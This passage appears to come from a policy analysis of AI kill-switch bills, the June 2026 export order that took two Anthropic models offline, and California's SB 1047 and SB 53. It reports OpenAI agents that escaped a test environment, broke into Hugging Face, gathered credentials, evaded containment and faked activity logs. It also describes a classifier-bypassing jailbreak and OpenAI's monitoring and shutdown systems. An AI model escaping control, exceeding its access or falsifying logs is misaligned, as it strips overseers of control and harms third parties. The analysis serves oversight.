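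A company that thought an order was mistaken would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider it, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and the bill would treat no response as a refusal. The company could also petition the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days of the order.

Keeping a shutdown in force during an appeal makes sense if the danger is real, since a company could otherwise delay the shutdown for days by filing a petition. But the appeal should then be quick, and the bill sets no deadline for the court.

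Like NC12, the bill sets no end date for an order, and it does not require the Secretary to lift one when the danger has passed. A company that fixed its model after three months would have missed both the 48-hour and the 60-day deadlines, and would need the Secretary's agreement to resume. This is the bill's worst defect as emergency law, and it would be simple to correct.

The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The higher fine would be ruinous for a company that earned only the qualifying $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. But it comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from a model might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply. The government could also ask a court to enforce an order, which is probably the stronger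 threat against the largest developers.

A clause on minor violations weakens the duty to maintain a working switch. Under the bill, a failure caused by a technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault found during routine maintenance. But the clause makes no exception for emergencies, so a company whose switch failed when the Secretary ordered a shutdown could repair it four weeks later and argue that it owed no penalty.

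### Would the Act have applied in July?

OpenAI would almost certainly have met the conditions for coverage through the models it sells. It is harder to determine whether the research model behind most of the break-in would be covered, because OpenAI never offered it to anybody. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes covered systems as those offered to third parties, which would exclude it. The draft is less clear, because it defines the technology by computing cost alone and requires only that the company offer it to third parties. The government could argue that once a company qualifies through one product, the duties extend to its other large models. The company would reply that "such technology" means the technology it sells. The government would have had an easier case about GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the intrusion, in a smaller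 role.

The testing exclusion is a bigger obstacle. In its first statement, OpenAI said the events occurred during an internal evaluation, which seems to put them squarely within "structured testing". A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models left the test environment, and that nobody was testing anything on Hugging Face's servers. This reading is more sensible, but the bill's wording doesn't favour it. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment and then also excludes *other* structured testing, which suggests that a test can be excluded even if its environment is not controlled.

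There would also have been an argument about whether the models pursued an unintended goal. OpenAI wrote in July that they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, which was the goal it had given them. On that account, only the means were unintended. The August account helps the government more because it describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials for the group. The agents also got around the controls meant to contain them, which resembles the bill's examples of loss of control. But the definition repeats the exclusion for testing, so winning this argument would not have been enough for the government.

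| Question | Answer for the July incident |
|---|---|
| Was OpenAI large enough? | Almost certainly |
| Did it offer the technology to third parties? | Not the main research model |
| Did the models pursue an unintended goal? | Arguable, and likelier on the August account |
| Did it happen outside structured testing? | Probably not, on the bill's wording |
| Could the Secretary have ordered a shutdown? | Probably not |

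An order would have achieved little anyway. OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alert, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The reporting duty might have done more good. The agents first reached the internet in May, during training, which is not obviously structured testing. If the bill had applied to the research model, and if the team's observations in late May had counted as the company becoming aware of an incident, a report would have been due around mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in. Officials might have ignored the report, but writing it would have forced somebody at OpenAI to ask what the agents were doing.

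Some exclusion for testing is necessary. Developers look for dangerous behaviour so that they can correct it before release, and a law that punished them for finding it would discourage them from looking. The exclusion could end when a system affects a computer or person outside the test. If the bill also stated clearly that it includes models companies use only internally, it would cover the July incident.

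### What OpenAI built without a law

OpenAI has since made many of the changes that a legislature might have demanded. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, the company said it was strengthening its safeguards because of the Hugging Face incident and early signs that an upcoming model called Astra might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks. It had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold in late August.

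These pauses slowed particular models more than they slowed the company. After OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments, the share of its processors working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Processors assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. A government that ordered a company to suspend one model should expect a similar shift. The shift does no harm if the government is worried only about that model, but slowing AI development generally would require a broader order.

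A second escape tested the new arrangements on 20 September, when an agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the work, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI had said in August that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert belonged in that category, they missed the deadline by about two hours. The response was still much faster than in July, when the agents had been active for weeks. After the September escape, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

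In November OpenAI described a central shutdown system for its research computers. Its *Control Room* reports that the system stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it, and that output also stops if the system itself fails. Each time a job requests more output from a model, the computers check whether the job still has permission to run, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Stopping a job therefore does not depend on the model's cooperation or on each researcher writing an off switch.

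Thirty-five seconds is less than half of one percent of the two and a half hours that people took in September, so a faster switch is of little use unless a person or an automatic rule triggers it sooner. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Automatic stopping will produce some false alarms, but halting a research job for an hour by mistake does much less harm than halting a public service for that long.

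The system shows that a large developer can build a fast off switch for its research models, which the Act may not cover. OpenAI says it has separate ways to take down the models in its public services. Neither method would stop a copy of a model running on somebody else's computers, and programs that agents left on another company's servers might keep running after the model stopped.

OpenAI could also weaken these measures if a competitor pulled ahead, and no outsider can order it to use them. The company seems to accept that voluntary measures are not enough. In a policy statement, it called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

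### The rival bill and the politics

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act give different arguments for it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares it to the brakes that let cars go fast, and expects developers who can stop their systems to release them sooner and win more customers. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, calls it a step in the right direction but says the risk of extinction needs further work. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The office's description of the poll mentions only the companies' capability, so the poll is weak evidence that voters support letting a cabinet secretary order a shutdown.

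Frazier raised several questions about kill switches, including who would use one, what it would shut off and when. The bill settles the first but only loosely defines the other two. Almost any unintended goal could count as a covered incident, and orders never expire, so a Secretary who wanted to pressure a disfavoured company could probably find a pretext. The proportionality requirement and the court of appeals would offer some protection, though a model's customers might leave before the court ruled.

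A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, deals with several of these problems. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including cyberattacks and a model evading control.

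| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| Models used only inside the company | Unclear | Included |
| End of an order | None specified | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final; a final order is renewable on a fresh finding |
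| Lifting an order early | No duty to do so | Required once the conditions are met or the risk has passed |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and wilful violations are criminal |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would also have to justify the order at an expedited hearing. That is fairer to companies than a petition that fails if nobody answers it. The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the July incident, since it treats loss of control as reportable and its summary mentions no general exclusion for testing. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because officials would have had to show that a model that had stolen test answers posed an imminent risk of killing 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. The Kill Switch Act's lower trigger would be more useful in such a case, unless its testing exclusion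 applied.

The two bills would conflict if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Homeland Security might then be able to act on lesser incidents but not on the most dangerous ones.

The two pairs of sponsors have also disagreed about state regulation. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevented states from going beyond federal standards. A revised summary that Trahan published on 19 November is closer to his position because it would keep state laws that offer more protection, but Broadband Breakfast reported later that month that no bill text had followed.

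In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January, when unpassed bills lapse. If he has to introduce it again, he should find it easier to get a hearing, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and will control the House from January.

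## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

About six weeks before the two American bills reached the House, the Commerce Department used a 2018 export-control law to take two of the world's most capable AI models offline. The law's main purpose is to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries. This was the closest the United States had come to using a shutdown power on a commercial model, although nobody thought the models were acting on their own.

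### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own software. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with hacking.

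Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The White House learned of it. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

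Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, and threatened penalties for noncompliance. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not order a shutdown, and American citizens and permanent residents could still lawfully use the models. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

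The shutdown might have been narrower with a month's notice. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data. A second, similar order might therefore cut off only foreigners. That would spare American customers, but it might also make the order easier to issue.

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, but he kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls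 on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The public had been able to use it for three days before losing access for nearly three weeks.

Anthropic cut off access to a model used around the world less than five hours after receiving the letter. A company that hosts its own model evidently doesn't need a statute to be able to do this. But Anthropic had kept the models running when officials only asked it to take them offline. This supports the claim that a government cannot rely on companies to stop voluntarily, provided that the officials were right about the danger and Anthropic wasn't resisting a mistaken request.

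### Export law as an emergency power

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive technology. The department usually does this through published rules, but it can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells the company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that the June 2026 order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

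Lutnick relied on two provisions. One regulates exports that could help the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other lets an agency impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the first provision is an odd basis for an order that covered every foreigner in the world.

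It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. A user abroad gets answers but never receives the model's parameters. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it wrote that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

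The government has two replies. The first is that large-scale access can give away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The second is that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But this would more readily justify controlling those answers than banning all foreign use of a model. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review calls the order's legal backing novel and uncertain. Legion LegalTech, a company whose Canadian staff had lost access, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The department withdrew the order a week later.

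Whatever its legality, the order lacked nearly all the restraints that emergency law usually contains. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. He gave no facts to support this and no standard by which another developer could judge its own model. The order applied "until further notice", and the letter explained how to apply for a licence but not what Anthropic had to fix. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the law that normally lets companies challenge federal agencies in court. Companies are left with narrower arguments, such as that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

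Congress learned of the order from the press. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Lieu and Obernolte, the lead sponsors of the two rival bills, wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), they asked what evidence he had, what would persuade him to lift the order, and whether the department had gone through the consultation and public notice that the Act requires for controls on emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said that letters imposing such orders do not require the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do (S&P Global, 2026).

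Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, compared the order with the grounding of an aircraft. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, an interview by Hendrix (2026), he said that when regulators ground a plane, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get the plane flying again, whereas Anthropic knew neither with any certainty.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

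David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He wrote that a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior official called the order a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Kessler told Congress that the government had assessed the risk itself, but it has not published an assessment.

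The order may have had a second reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials also suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Unlike the jailbreak, this would explain why the order included Mythos 5, which the public could not use anyway, and why Lutnick relied on a rule about foreign intelligence. The government hasn't published evidence for this suspicion either.

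Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed nothing special, since less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It said every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one. It reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong, both before and after the company improved them.

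Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, since it had recently filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. But it named the models it had compared, so others could check its claim. Stamos, who organised an open letter against the order and now works for an AI security company, agreed with the claim. He said that Amazon had obtained individual flaws, whereas Mythos is exceptional because it can search a huge program for hours and then build complete, working attacks.

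This is good evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little help, but it doesn't rule out a worse one. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 with safeguards added, and Amazon had found a way around them. Officials could reasonably wonder whether somebody else would find a jailbreak that unlocked more. Anthropic itself had predicted that people would eventually find universal jailbreaks, which unlock a broad range of harmful abilities. But if the possibility of a worse jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no company could keep a powerful model on sale. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

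The dispute was about hacking and espionage. Officials did not cite human extinction, and a government that thought an AI takeover impossible could have issued the same order, so the episode is weak evidence about how fear of extinction affects law-making. Some critics did blame Anthropic's dire warnings for the government's reaction. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, wrote that one reaps what one sows. But Anthropic's warnings had mainly concerned what Mythos could do in a cyberattack.

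### The remedy and the costs

Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company says it blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases, but that figure covers only a technique Anthropic already knew about. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, though Anthropic has not said how many more. Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers the blocked requests instead. As an illustration, if programmers sent 50 million requests a day and the new classifier wrongly flagged one more in every thousand, 50,000 extra requests a day would go to the weaker model.

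The company also proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which may matter more. It would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right. The June order lacked a trigger, and officials could use such a scale as one. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and a government should independently check any standard written by companies it regulates before adopting it.

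Customers suffered less than they might have, because few had yet built Fable 5 into important systems. Stamos thought that a sudden loss of Opus 4.8, which companies had used for longer, would cause serious failures around the world. Network defenders had more reason to complain. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in June, and the order interrupted their search for flaws that attackers might find first. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives signed the letter asking the government to lift its ban. One legal expert told Bloomberg Government that developers might now be less willing to share models with the government, since Anthropic had cooperated and lost its product anyway. A person close to the company had told Reuters that officials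 tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

The order also cut off allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. A week earlier, President Trump had signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The order took that kind of assurance away from allies. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, says such countries face an unpleasant choice between American models they could lose at any time and weaker ones, often open and Chinese, that carry other risks. Widespread use of Chinese models would defeat part of the purpose of an export control.

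### Voluntary review

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had told agencies to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. Under his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), a developer could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

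The order states that its section on reviews does not authorise compulsory licensing. A later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the export letter did not violate the order. But the letter changed what a voluntary request meant. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release.

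OpenAI agreed. It released the model to about 20 organisations the next day, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this should not become the long-term default. After further government testing, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that companies did not need such approval.

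The official was right about the executive order, but a company that had just seen two Anthropic models go offline had good reason to say yes. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system, even though no licensing law exists.

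A review before release also misses dangers that arise in internal tests, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

The administration finished the detailed framework for reviews in early August but did not publish it. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that officials told companies it would cover only closed models for now. Leaving out open-weight models may help smaller developers and researchers, but it is hard to justify on safety grounds. Reviewing these models before release is especially valuable because developers cannot recall them afterward.

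### Who controls access

The secrecy favours large companies, because a start-up cannot easily design a model to pass a test it has never seen. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the big developers had read the rules, while open-source developers had mostly been left out.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects more broadly that export controls and restricted releases give a few companies and agencies control over a technology on which everyone else will depend. It adds that these measures may draw money and attention away from repairing vulnerable computer systems. This second point resembles the distraction claim, but here the fear drawing attention is that dangerous models will fall into the wrong hands, and the neglected work is ordinary security. As evidence of neglect, the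 article cites a proposed $700 million cut to the federal cybersecurity agency. The cut suggests misplaced priorities, but it doesn't show that access restrictions caused them.

The article also cites an estimate that open models are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones, so restricting closed models would gain little time. Six months could still be valuable if defenders used them to fix flaws that attackers would soon be able to find, and the article accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. The order of 12 June gave defenders no such advantage, because it took the model away from them too. The arrangement of 26 June was more sensible, since approved defenders had Mythos 5 while the public still had neither model. Its weakness was that one cabinet secretary could change the list whenever he liked. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration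 secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other.

### The case for a statute

People who want a shutdown law can cite the June order as proof that the government already has such a power in practice. If so, Congress has to decide whether to limit it. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models, limited to four specified kinds of risk, with an outside assessment first and protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress would accept a temporary power with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

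Opponents can cite the same order as a warning against giving officials more power. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a threat to its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She wrote that national security was no "blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

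Her ruling concerned a different order, and Sacks denied that the export controls had anything to do with the Pentagon's dispute. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Stamos suggested that officials had either panicked about something they did not fully understand or wanted an excuse to punish a company they disliked. The public evidence fits both explanations. It would have been easier to tell which was right if the government had been required to publish its reasons.

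A statute would help only if officials could not avoid its deadlines and hearings by continuing to send private export letters. The FRONTIER Act's exclusive procedure might not prevent this, because it covers only imminent catastrophic risks and Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence in his letter. The Center for American Progress wants its safeguards to apply whatever legal authority the government uses, which would cover export letters too.

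## California's catastrophic-risk bills: SB 1047 and SB 53

Almost two years before the Kill Switch Act reached Congress, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest AI models to keep the ability to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require an off switch. Neither bill authorized officials to order a shutdown, although SB 1047 would have allowed the state's attorney general to ask a court for an injunction.

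### The two texts

SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers, before training a covered model, to have the capability "to promptly enact a full shutdown" and to write down when they would use it. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off customers who trained or ran such models. Above all, developers would have had to take reasonable care that their models did not cause or enable a critical harm, and a court could have decided afterwards whether they had.

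SB 53 regulates information instead. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and respond to incidents, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They must follow the framework or face a penalty. But each company writes its own framework, so it can reduce the risk of breaking it by promising little. It can also change the framework, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

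| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 training operations |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or something comparably grave | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care | Publish a framework and follow it |
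| Shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30%, for violations that caused harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's penalty could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum penalty amounts to 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that can be penalized. Developers below SB 53's revenue threshold still have some duties under the law, such as reporting incidents, but face no penalty for ignoring them.

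SB 53's definition of a catastrophe also requires that a model give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The damage must come from a single incident, so harm that builds up across thousands of separate victims, as with sexual deepfakes, cannot qualify however large the total.

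### Why Newsom signed one and vetoed the other

Eight of California's members of Congress urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, calling its concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, had made the distraction argument against the bill that summer, complaining that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable ones such as misinformation and non-consensual deepfakes. The legislature's record that year does not support this argument well, since Newsom signed several laws against election deepfakes twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047. The bill may still have taken attention from other subjects that deserved it.

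Meta objected that SB 1047 relied "on standards that do not exist", in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. The complaint was fair, because the field was young and nobody could say exactly what reasonable care required. But supporters pointed out that California already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and that courts regularly apply this rule to new technologies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the rule in its analysis of the bill.

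Newsom himself objected to SB 1047's threshold. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", a line quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He added that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. Yet SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The best defence of his inconsistency is that a badly placed threshold does less damage in a disclosure law, because a company that is wrongly covered only has to publish some documents.

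After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener then expanded SB 53 to follow the group's advice. Winshell (2025) writes in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened the bill further and that it traded away safety and liability provisions. Under the version that passed, most verification is voluntary.

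### Shutting down a model that anyone can download

Much of the anger at SB 1047 came from people who released or used open-weight models. Early drafts defined a full shutdown so loosely that developers feared they would have to stop copies running on strangers' computers, which is impossible. The final text covered only training and the models, including modified versions, that the developer itself controlled, so Meta would have needed the ability to shut down models on its own servers but not copies run by others.

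SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only the copies of a model that its developer controlled. This made the duty workable, but it could leave dangerous copies running elsewhere. A released model is a large file. One with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. A government could order websites to remove the file, but people who already had it could keep running it. Ordering data centres to stop running the model would help more, especially against someone running thousands of copies at once, and SB 1047's duties on computing clusters could have made such an order easier to carry out. These measures would do little about one server in an office, or a data centre in a country that ignored the order.

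The important decision is therefore whether to release the model. SB 1047 would have affected that decision for open-weight developers, because their duty of care would have extended to modified versions. Responsibility would have passed to whoever modified the model only if they spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations on further training. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that, so the original developer would usually have remained responsible.

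Meta warned that this would jeopardise open models on which start-ups and small businesses rely. The damage could have been considerable, since cautious legal departments might have blocked harmless releases. But the bill made developers liable only for failing to take reasonable care, not for every misuse, and it makes sense to expect more care before a release that nobody can reverse. The bill would in any case have had a limited effect on the worldwide supply of open models. Wiener himself now says that "the genie is out of the bottle", with countless open models already available, many of them developed overseas.

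SB 53 mostly avoids the problem. A developer that releases the weights of a frontier model must publish a transparency report before or at release, as it would if it sold access. The law provides no way to recall the model afterward.

### What SB 53 has produced

The leading developers had already published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, as the law's findings acknowledge. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published one written specifically for it. SB 53 made it possible to fine a large developer for breaking the promises in its framework. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

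She had told the hearing about a law that had just failed to cover the most obvious kind of incident. About 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, but Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk, except during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The wording of this exclusion is narrower than KQED reported. KQED said the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking and had not asked the agents to deceive it. Mission Local reports that the agents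 faked parts of their own activity logs.

There was thus a credible argument that OpenAI had to report the incident, but it is hard to show that agents seeking the answers to a test materially raised the risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Office of Emergency Services reasonably says that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy, and the law serves that purpose poorly if hundreds of agents can attack another company without anyone having to report it to the state.

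Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. The bill defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and it made no exception for tests. OpenAI could still have disputed the degree of risk. The bill's shutdown duty would have changed little, because OpenAI's failure was in detection. An outside auditor asking how the company monitored its agents might have changed more.

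The closest thing to an independent check was an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI invited. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident. Their report provides useful evidence about the agents but little about whether OpenAI followed its own framework.

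The public cannot count the reports that developers have filed under SB 53. The law exempts them from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start producing yearly summaries, with anonymized and aggregated figures, until 2027. New York's RAISE Act follows much the same model, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

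Employees could supply what the reports leave out. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments left too few of them protected. SB 53's special protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. The OpenAI team that saw agents leaving each other messages in May might not have qualified. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation, but an engineer who notices something dangerous yet lawful has less protection.

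### The lawsuit against OpenAI

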